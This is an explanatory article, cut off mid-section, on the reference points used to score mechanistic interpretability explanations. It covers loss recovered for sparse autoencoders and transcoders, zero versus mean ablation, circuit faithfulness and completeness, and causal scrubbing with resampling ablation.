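# Reference points for scoring explanations of neural networks: ablation baselines, trivial models and equivalent training compute

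## How an explanation is given a score

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow. It produces explanations of parts of a network, such as a list of the features one layer represents or a small set of components that together carry out one task. Researchers often test an explanation by substituting it for the part it describes and measuring how much worse the network performs. That number means little without a reference point, which can be the performance of the network with that part knocked out, of a trivial predictor such as a table of common word pairs, or of a weaker network trained with less computing power. The same explanation can look nearly perfect against one reference point and poor against another.

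### Loss, activations and components

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Its loss on a dataset is the average over all positions, measured in nats.

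A loss of 0 would require the model to give the right token a probability of 1 every time, which no model can do because text is partly unpredictable. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 3 nats to about 5%. Each further nat divides the probability by about 2.7. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8, and a damaged model can do worse than that by giving high probabilities to wrong tokens. For intact models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports losses of 3.96 for GPT-2, which is old and small, 2.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.51 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

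The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input.

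The model's activations are the numbers that these parts produce on a given input. A component is any part whose output an experimenter can single out, such as a head, a neuron or a whole MLP. A site is where the experimenter intervenes, such as the residual stream after layer 12. To ablate a component is to overwrite its output, for example with zeros or its average over a dataset, so that it no longer carries information about the current input.

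### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible because few features are active at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that grew out of this idea. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that encodes an activation vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the vector from those features.

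Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Qwen2.5-3B that describe each vector of 2,048 numbers using 64 active features from a dictionary of 16,384. The vector rebuilt from these features never exactly matches the original. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write every activation as a reconstruction plus an error term, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in their SAEs.

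An SAE describes the network's state at one place, while a transcoder imitates a computation. It takes an MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output, also using a few active features. The training loss in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) is the squared difference between the two outputs plus a penalty on feature activity. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace every MLP with such transcoders and call the result a replacement model. On test prompts that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but without high confidence, their largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original half the time. Crosscoders are a more general class that can read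 from and reconstruct many layers together.

Reconstruction error, the distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one, is the obvious score for any of these, but a small error can matter more than a large one if it affects something the model depends on. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders in Gemma 3 4B with a cruder substitute, which kept only the most active neurons of the MLP and passed the result through one trained linear map. The cruder substitute had much higher reconstruction error but changed the model's output probabilities less, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence and transcoders usually are not. Still, the two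 measures can rank the same substitutes in different orders.

Researchers run the model up to the chosen site, replace the activation there with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record the loss.

### Loss recovered

The simplest way to report such a run is to give the added loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, inserting a standard SAE adds 0.081 nats for GPT-2, 0.089 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. These figures are hard to interpret. They are small compared with the models' losses of 2.7 to 4 nats, but that comparison makes the SAE look better than it should, because much of that loss is unpredictability that no model could remove.

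The usual remedy is to place the result on a scale from "nothing explained" to "everything explained". This takes three runs over the same text: one with the original model (L_model), one with the explanation inserted (L_expl), and one that stands for having explained nothing (L_ref, the reference loss). The score, loss recovered, is

S = (L_ref − L_expl) / (L_ref − L_model).

For SAEs, the third run normally replaces the activation with zeros. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%, and one that returns its input unchanged scores 100%. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses an equivalent formula, with the signs flipped in both the numerator and the denominator. Mendoza-Smith was still using the formula in July 2026, over 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens. Because an SAE can score 100% by copying the activation,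 the score has to be read alongside the number of features the SAE uses.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats. Inserting an SAE raises the loss to 3, and replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 13. Then S = (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%. The score is close to 100% even though the typical probability of the right token drops from 13.5% to 5%, because the SAE adds only 1 nat of loss while zeroing the activation adds 11.

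S can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Mendoza-Smith reports a score of −0.55 for an ordinary SAE at the last layer of Pythia-70M. The original loss there is 3.44 and the zero-ablation loss is 8.75, so the SAE must have raised the loss to about 11.7, more than replacing the activations with zeros did.

### What changes when the reference changes

Write D for the added loss, L_expl − L_model, and G for the gap, L_ref − L_model. The formula then reduces to

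1 − S = D / G.

The unexplained share is the added loss divided by the gap. Now choose another reference loss, with gap G′. The added loss stays as it was, because neither of the two runs behind it involved the reference. Hence

1 − S′ = (1 − S) × G / G′.

When the reference loss changes, the new unexplained share is the old share multiplied by the old gap and divided by the new gap. In the example, the unexplained share is 1/11 and the old gap is 11. With the same SAE and model, a reference loss of 7 instead of 13 would make the gap 5, the unexplained share 1/5 and the score 80%. A reference loss of 4 would give a score of 50%, 3 would give zero, and 2.5 would give −100%.

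The conversion needs both gaps. A reader who has only the score cannot do the conversion or recover the added loss without knowing the original loss and the reference loss. Some researchers who report the score also doubt it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, reports its largest SAE's score of 98.2% in a footnote and proposes expressing the added loss as training compute instead.

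Changing the reference multiplies all the unexplained shares by the same number when the explanations are of the same model at the same site and are tested on the same text. The explanation that adds less loss therefore scores higher under every reference, provided the reference loss is above the original model's. The ratios between unexplained shares also stay the same, so if one SAE leaves half as much unexplained as another, it does so under any reference. A researcher who wants to know which of two SAEs for layer 12 predicts better can ignore the choice of reference.

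The protection does not hold between sites or between models, because each has its own gap. Mendoza-Smith publishes the original and zero-ablation losses for each layer, so readers can convert scores back to nats. The Pythia rows in the table are for ordinary SAEs, while the Qwen rows are for a design that saves storage by limiting each feature to 7 of the 2,048 numbers in the vector.

| SAE | Original loss | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered | Added loss (nats) |
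|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 3.44 | 8.93 | 0.938 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3.44 | 12.73 | 0.947 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 2.29 | 15.98 | 0.828 | 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 2.29 | 23.30 | 0.875 | 2.63 |

In both models, the SAE with the higher score raised the loss more. Replacing the activations with zeros at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B raises the loss to 23 nats, and with a gap of 21 nats almost any SAE scores well. If both Qwen layers had used a reference loss of 10, the scores would have been about 0.69 for layer 12 and 0.66 for layer 24, reversing their order. The Qwen scores varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.02, so it is not certain which of the two SAEs is better. But the same averages give opposite orders in per cent and in nats, entirely because of the reference.

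Scores are also hard to compare between models, even when the score is the added loss. The models' original losses differ, their vocabularies split the same text into different tokens, and recovering a tenth of a nat may be much harder in a strong model than in a weak one.

### Circuits, and the second job of ablation

Other explanations identify which parts of the network matter for a task. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer should be "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads, some of which detect that John appears twice, while others copy the remaining name to the output.

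To test a circuit, researchers leave it intact and ablate the rest of the model. They usually measure the result on the task itself, often by the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model gives the right answer to the probability it gives the wrong one. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. Ablating everything outside the circuit gave a value that differed from this by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

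That percentage has a reference point too, though an unstated one. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's puts the zero of the scale where the model has no preference between the names. A model with every component ablated need not land there. Marks and colleagues therefore measure from the fully ablated model, and their version is now common:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

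Here m is the measure of performance, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit (the model with all components ablated). If m is minus the loss, this is the formula for loss recovered, with L_ref as the loss of the empty circuit. If the empty circuit in the example above had a logit difference of 1, a circuit at 3.10 would score 2.10/2.56, or 82%, instead of 87%.

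The two formulas look alike, but researchers use ablation differently in each. When they score an SAE, they use ablation only to compute the reference loss, L_ref. They ablate nothing in the run with the SAE inserted, so L_expl is the same whether they use zeros, averages or something else to represent "nothing explained". When they score a circuit, they also ablate everything outside it, so the choice of ablation affects both L_expl and L_ref.

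The conversion rule then no longer holds, and the ranking of explanations is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. For example, a circuit may need an outside component to supply its usual average output as a constant offset. The circuit keeps working if the experimenter replaces that component's output with its average, but it may fail if the experimenter replaces the output with zeros. A rival circuit that doesn't need the offset can therefore score lower than the first circuit when averages are used and higher when zeros are used, on the same model and task. Wang and colleagues suspected such offsets when they chose averages over zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) later found that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often shift faithfulness scores significantly.

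Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that if the components outside the circuit suppress the right answer on balance, ablating them lets the circuit score higher than the full model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore splits faithfulness into two measures. One rewards higher performance without limit, and the other penalises any distance from 1, above or below.

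### Completeness

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which suffices for the task. Each is faithful when tested alone, but an explanation that names only one misses half of what the model does. They found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive took over.

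One test of a circuit requires that removing any subset K of it from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two performing about equally. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to try them all. For one such circuit, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no serious discrepancy, but a step-by-step search for the worst subset found discrepancies of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference of 3.56.

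Later work mostly uses a cheaper test. It ablates the circuit, keeps the rest, and scores what remains on the same scale:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M∖C is the model without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0: alone it does everything the full model does, and without it the model does no better than with all components ablated. For the agreement of verbs with their subjects in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found in 2024 that fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms explained most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since come close to the ideal on both scores with some 200 neurons. They worked on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the neurons inside the MLP where the earlier work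 had used its output, and had a better method for picking them.

In practice, the two scores can differ for the same circuit. *Sparse Transformer* reports circuits with a median of 12 neurons that reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the right token. For some prompts, removing such a circuit leaves much of that probability intact, which suggests that the model has other routes to the same answer.

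The terminology is not settled. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report "kill", the share of performance lost when they overwrite the circuit. On the same ablation, kill equals 1 minus completeness, so a higher value is better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classifies the test as one of "necessity" and measures it as plain accuracy, without using an empty circuit to define zero.

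Confusingly, people also use "completeness" to mean the share of performance or computation that an explanation accounts for. This is closer to faithfulness, and a higher score is better. Ameisen and colleagues publish a "completeness score" of this kind for their graphs of a model's computation on a single prompt. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error terms. One of their graphs scores 0.80, which is a good result. In the sense used by Arora and colleagues, 0.80 would be a bad result, because it would mean that the model kept four fifths of its performance after losing the circuit that was supposed to produce it.

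## The case for setting a component to zero or to its mean

Loss recovered and faithfulness both require a reference run that represents having explained nothing. The easiest way to get one is to replace the component's output with zeros. This requires no dataset, random draws or training, so two laboratories with the same model, site and test text will get the same reference loss.

Setting a block's output to zero also has a clear meaning in a transformer: it amounts to deleting the block, because each block only adds to the residual stream. The rise in loss measures how much the rest of the existing network depends on the block.

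### From a one-layer model to Gemma-7B

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first large SAE study, used zeros in this way. It studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons, and took the rise in loss from zeroing the MLP as the total that an explanation of it could account for. Replacing the MLP's activations with the output of an SAE with 4,096 features raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing did, so the SAE recovered 79% of that total. An SAE with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

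Zero is easy to defend here because the neurons in this model output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so each of them often takes that value. Even so, Bricken and colleagues warned against reading much into the percentage, because they expected each further gain to need more features than the last. Their own figures fit that expectation, since 32 times as many features cut the unexplained share by a factor of less than four.

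Google DeepMind applied the score to much larger models in 2024. The conference version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, compared ordinary SAEs, which tend to underestimate how strongly features are active, with gated SAEs, which detect which features are active separately from estimating how strongly. For the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an ordinary SAE with 27.8 active features per token scored 97.2%, and a gated SAE with 28.0 scored 98.5%.

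In an appendix, they call zero ablation "arguably too poor a baseline" and say that the mean is better justified. They kept zeros mostly for continuity with Anthropic's work, and because anyone who uses a mean has to explain where it comes from. The choice did not affect their conclusions, because they were comparing SAEs at the same site in the same model.

Researchers still use zeros as the reference for SAEs, as Mendoza-Smith did in July 2026 when testing the storage-saving design. At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, where each activation has 512 numbers, the unrestricted SAE recovered 94.7% of the loss. Limiting each feature to 200 numbers reduced this to 90.2%, a limit of 50 gave 85.9%, and a limit of 7 gave 81.7%. The tightest limit left 73 times fewer learned values to store. Because all four scores share one reference, the choice of reference doesn't affect their order.

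The paper's headline figure is less reliable because it is a ratio of two scores, which depends on the reference. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, the compact SAE, with 7 numbers per feature, scored 0.828 and the unrestricted one 0.983. Mendoza-Smith summarises this as retaining 84% of the unrestricted SAE's score with 293 times fewer values. If the reference loss were 10 nats instead of the 15.98 that zero ablation gives, the ratio would be about 72% for the same two SAEs. The compact SAE adds about ten times as much loss as the unrestricted one, whatever the reference.

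### Keeping the constant part

A component's average output is often far from zero. Later layers were trained with that average present, so setting the component to zero removes a constant they depend on as well as the information about the current text. Setting it to its mean keeps the constant, so the mean is the better reference for measuring how much that information matters.

The tables of Rajamanoharan and colleagues show roughly how large the constant part can be. An SAE adds a fixed vector, its bias, to its features' contributions. If hardly any features are active, it outputs nearly the same vector for every token, which is a rough stand-in for the mean. For the MLP at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, an SAE with an average of 0.2 active features per token scored 42% with zeroing as the reference, so much of the damage from zeroing that MLP must come from losing a constant. If the loss with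 this nearly empty SAE were the reference, a gated SAE with 45 active features would score about 81% instead of 89%.

If the reference is the mean, an SAE's score should approach zero as its number of active features approaches zero. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, uses the mean for its scores and treats switching off all of an SAE's features as nearly equivalent to outputting the mean. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses both references. It measures reconstruction error against a predictor that always outputs the mean activation, but uses zeros as the reference for loss. An SAE that output only the mean would score exactly 0 on the first measure and usually more than 0 on the second.

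Mean ablation can also fail as a reference where zero ablation works. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B with its mean improved the model's predictions, which they connected with a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. With the mean as the reference, the gap between the reference loss and the original loss would have been negative and the score meaningless. Zeroing the output raised the loss from 2.54 to 3.08, so the gap was still positive. Against zeros, SAEs with practically no active features scored 121%, because they lowered the loss from 2.54 to 2.43.

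The case for means is stronger when testing circuits, because the experimenter overwrites everything outside the circuit. Overwriting with zeros can remove thousands of constants in one run. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues used means to test circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence templates, they selected components using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by measuring the logit difference between the two verb forms.

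This test produced the circuits of about 200 neurons that came close to the ideal on faithfulness and completeness. Even with an older selection method, circuits of neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the MLPs' outputs. When Arora and colleagues repeated part of the work with zeros, the neurons inside the MLPs still gave the smallest circuits, and the newer selection method still beat the older one.

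The choice of ablation can change how circuits rank. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments and adds a second run with means, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests two ways of finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its own method scores between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, means and two kinds of random replacement. Ablating one head at a time scores 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means. The paper's method scores higher with every replacement, though the size of its lead varies.

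### Which mean?

Zero is the same vector in every study, but to use a mean, the researcher must first specify which text and token positions to average over.

The text used to compute the mean determines what the circuit has to explain. A mean over the task's own prompts preserves everything those prompts have in common. In the agreement task, that includes the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to account for whether the verb is singular or plural. With a mean over general web text, the circuit would also have to predict that a verb comes next. Both tests are reasonable, but a faithfulness of 0.9 on one is not comparable with 0.9 on the other.

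A component may behave quite differently at the start of a prompt and at the end. A separate mean for each position preserves whatever is typical of that position, which a pooled mean would discard. *Conditional Co-Ablation* pools all the positions in 96 prompts, so a head gets the same replacement everywhere. Arora and colleagues treat a neuron at two positions as two separate parts of the circuit, each with its own mean. This is practical with templates, which put the subject in the same place in every sentence.

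When prompts differ in length, the researcher also has to decide which positions correspond. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares sums written as symbols, text and code. It counts positions backwards from the final token and computes its means from pairs of numbers not used in the test.

Mean ablation can also be limited to certain tokens. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests circuits that keep track of which objects are in which boxes. It replaces the heads outside the circuit with their means over 500 random examples from the same dataset, but only at tokens considered inessential. Every head still works normally at the object names, the box labels and the last token. This leaves more of the model running than replacement at every position would, which makes it easier for a circuit to look faithful.

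Zero ablation requires only one of these decisions, namely where to apply it. Someone who wants to reproduce a published score may therefore prefer it, even though means are better justified.

### Why the site matters

When an experimenter zeroes one MLP or attention block, later layers can still read the token itself and everything the other blocks have added to the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream itself leaves the same vector of zeros at every position, so later layers have no information about the text.

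The table shows how this changes the scores of three gated SAEs from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. All three are at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, which has an original loss of 2.54.

| Site | Loss with zeros | Gap (nats) | Active features | Added loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 17.05 | 28.0 | 0.2505 | 98.5% |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 0.146 | 32.7 | 0.0157 | 89.2% |
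| Attention output | 2.57 | 0.030 | 22.8 | 0.0035 | 88.2% |

The SAE for the residual stream has by far the best score but adds 16 times as much loss as the SAE for the MLP. It even adds more loss than deleting the layer's MLP altogether (0.146 nats).

The contrast is even greater at layer 13, where zeroing the attention output adds 0.014 nats and zeroing the residual stream adds 27.8, about 2,000 times as much. An SAE for the residual stream that added 1 nat there would still score 96%, while an SAE for the attention output that added 0.01 nats would score below 30%.

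Part of this difference is real, since the residual stream carries more information than any single block. But a model with no information about the text could still assign equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which would give a loss of about 12.45 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured almost exactly this loss when they zeroed the residual stream at layer 27, the last layer, after which the model only converts the result into probabilities. At layer 13 the loss was 30.4, because the remaining layers turned the zeros into high probabilities for wrong tokens. More than half of the gap at that layer therefore comes from the model doing worse than a uniform guess.

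Knowing the type of site is not enough to correct for this. Zeroing most of the MLPs they tested in Gemma-7B did little harm, but zeroing the one in the last layer raised the loss to 26.1. An SAE for that MLP scored 99.1% while adding 0.22 nats to the loss, whereas an SAE at layer 13 with slightly more active features scored only 82.2% while adding 0.008 nats. Using means would not solve this either, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that replacing the residual stream with its mean also typically does far more damage than doing the same to an MLP's output.

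### Raw losses beside the score

Defenders of the practice reply that nobody has to rely on the percentage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues print the original loss, the loss with the SAE and the loss with zeros in place of the SAE's output in their results tables, so that readers can rescale the scores. This is particularly useful when scores are close to 100%. An ordinary SAE scored 97.2% and a gated one 98.5%, but the ordinary SAE added 0.49 nats of loss, about twice the gated SAE's 0.25. The group's next paper on SAEs reported the added loss instead of loss recovered.

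*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the added loss, without a normalised score, to compare standard SAEs with a version that carries the activations' main direction of variation around the SAE and restores it afterwards. The change cut the added loss by 43.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, and by 0.6% in Pythia-70M. These percentages compare one added loss with another, so they involve no ablation.

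A commenter on *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* prefers to plot the logarithm of the added loss, which has a similar advantage. On a log scale, dividing every value by the gap moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so the distance between two SAEs stays the same whichever reference the researcher picks.

Publishing raw losses only partly solves the problem. Readers of the Gated SAE tables can calculate the added loss but not the score against the mean, because the tables do not give the loss under mean ablation. They would have to run the model themselves or use a nearly empty SAE as an approximation. For circuits, rescaling is impossible even when all the losses are published. Publishing more numbers also does not answer the objection of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that setting a component to zero or to its mean can put a network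 into states that never occur when it processes real text.

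## The case for using activations from other inputs

Redwood's alternative is resampling ablation, which replaces a component's output with the value it has on another input, drawn at random. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue for it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They take the claim that a component doesn't matter for a task to mean that the network may need values of the usual kind from it, but the task doesn't depend on which value goes with which input. If that is true, the value from a random other input should work just as well. A stronger reading, that the network doesn't use the output at all, is less sensible because it implies that overwriting the output with enormous numbers would do no harm, when in practice this would wreck the model.

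The group built a general test on this idea, called causal scrubbing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as one of two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

Resampling one component tests only whether that component is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what the relevant components compute.

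1. The researcher draws the network as a graph, in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries a value from one node to another. A second, simpler graph states the hypothesis. The researcher matches every node of the simple graph to a node of the network. Any network node left without a match is irrelevant according to the hypothesis.
2. A program picks an input from the dataset and works backwards from the network's output. Wherever a node receives a value from an irrelevant node, the program substitutes the value from a random other input.
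3. Wherever a node receives a value from a relevant node, the program picks another input on which that relevant node should, according to the hypothesis, compute the same thing. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 for the relevant node using the new input, and continues until it reaches the raw inputs.
4. The program computes the loss against the original input's correct answer, and averages over many inputs.

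Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks the same for the second, and node D outputs whether either check succeeded. Node C also feeds into D, but the hypothesis treats it as irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), A's value can be replaced with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. B's value can't be replaced this way, because the second number is 6 in one input and 0 in the other. C's value can come from any input.

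The program can also swap at D, for example to (1, 9, 2), where one of the two checks still succeeds. A's value must then come from an input whose first number is 3 or less, even though the original input began with a 5. One run can therefore mix values from many inputs. The program makes every swap that the hypothesis allows, all at once. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay about the same.

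### Three arguments against zeros and means

Chan and colleagues argue that zero and mean ablation instead test whether the model would work just as well with the component deleted. They give three ways these ablations can mislead.

A component may never output zero or its mean value. If its output is always close to either +5 or −5, for example, its mean may be 0, and the later layers were never trained on a 0 from it.

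The later layers' response is then partly due to chance. For example, a model that predicts a quantity might happen to give higher predictions when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then make the model worse on data where its predictions are already too high, so the component would look important, but would improve it on data where its predictions are too low.

The remaining argument is that a constant removes variation the model may rely on. Chan and colleagues give the example of a model trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the model uses M3 instead and performs almost as well.

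Suppose the right answer is +1 or −1 equally often, M2 normally supplies it, and M3 supplies it only when M2 outputs 0. M2's mean output is then 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both set M2's output to 0. M3 then supplies the answer, the model still gets every answer right, and M2 appears to do nothing. A resampled value for M2 is still +1 or −1, so M3 stays inactive and the model is right only half the time, which shows that it was using M2.

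Chan and colleagues call their example somewhat unrealistic, but real networks do compensate for missing parts, even without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution to the model's preferred token. They ablated the layer by resampling, so a resampled value can still activate a backup, unlike in the three-module example.

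Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, use mean ablation to test circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and they answer all three arguments. They say that unusual values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, and that the values should then hurt much more often than they help. Accidental effects should therefore make a circuit look worse than it is. To guard against hidden reliance on variation, they also ablate the circuit itself and check that performance collapses, which they say reduces the risk without removing it.

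This is a reasonable defence of a test on a circuit chosen in advance. It is weaker when an algorithm chooses the circuit by its loss under mean ablation, because the search can then favour circuits whose loss is low by accident. Gao and colleagues find their circuits by such a search, and they concede that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

### Shuffled labels as the reference

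Chan and colleagues need a reference loss to turn the loss after scrubbing into a percentage. To get it, they shuffle the correct answers among the inputs and score each of the model's unchanged outputs against the answer to some other input. This is equivalent to resampling the output of the whole network. The emptiest possible hypothesis, that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, then scores 0%.

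The shuffled-label loss is higher than the loss of a calibrated predictor that doesn't use the input, which gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency. Suppose there are two equally common answers and the model always gives the right one a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.105 nats. After shuffling, half the outputs still match their answer and the other half give it a probability of 0.1, so the loss averages 0.105 and 2.303, which is 1.204. The calibrated predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. The shuffled outputs do worse because they are as confident as before but no longer related to the answer.

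An explanation that made the model answer 50–50 on every input would therefore score 46% on this scale, even though it contains no information about the input. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.99, the same explanation would score 70%. Chan and colleagues accept the higher reference because they want to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. They also warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

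The problem is smaller for causal scrubbing than it would be for SAEs. With an empty hypothesis, the scrubbed model gives confident answers to the wrong inputs, which is what the reference measures. A poor SAE reconstruction might instead make the model's predictions less confident, which would improve the SAE's score.

### The induction-head experiment

The group tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and on a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. In the language model, they studied two induction heads, which help continue a sequence that has appeared before. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text that now ends in "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed "Durs" before and raises its probability.

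An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine which positions to attend to. It then copies information, called the value, from those positions. On the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens. Its keys come from a first-layer head that copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "ley" also stores the fact that the previous token was "Durs".

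*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on web text. The experimenters measured loss only after tokens for which earlier repetition in the text tends to predict the next token better than a table of word pairs does. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of both induction heads with outputs from other texts. They used 0.213 as the reference loss instead of the loss with shuffled labels, so a score of 0% means the induction heads contribute nothing and 100% means they work as normal.

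They then ran the model while feeding the induction heads the right text only along the paths named in the hypothesis, and a different text along every other path. They tested the claims about values, keys and queries separately and then together, and revised the hypothesis several times.

| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
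| Standard account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| Adds every first-layer head, with attention patterns from another text | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens for keys and queries | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for keys and queries | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as looking only at the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
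| Adds a rule for tokens where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account is largely right about the values but leaves out much of what goes into the queries. For example, three first-layer heads mostly attend to other copies of the current token, and the induction heads use their output. The fourth hypothesis has the highest score, but the experimenters preferred the later ones because they are more specific. A hypothesis that leaves heads intact doesn't have to explain what they do. If a hypothesis held that everything matters but made no claim about what any part computes, it would allow no swaps and score 100%.

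The 35% score also depends on the reference, which was the model without working induction heads, with a loss of 0.213 nats. The standard account raised the loss by only about 0.034 nats, to 0.194. With a reference loss of 1 nat, the score would have been 96%. Because the reference loss was so close to the full model's, a small increase in loss showed up as a large gap in the explanation.

### Pushing the model towards another answer

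A resampled value removes information about the current input and inserts information about a different one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. In their example, a model uses a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component stopped carrying information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component carried its value from the other input, the model would give the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss would be infinite.

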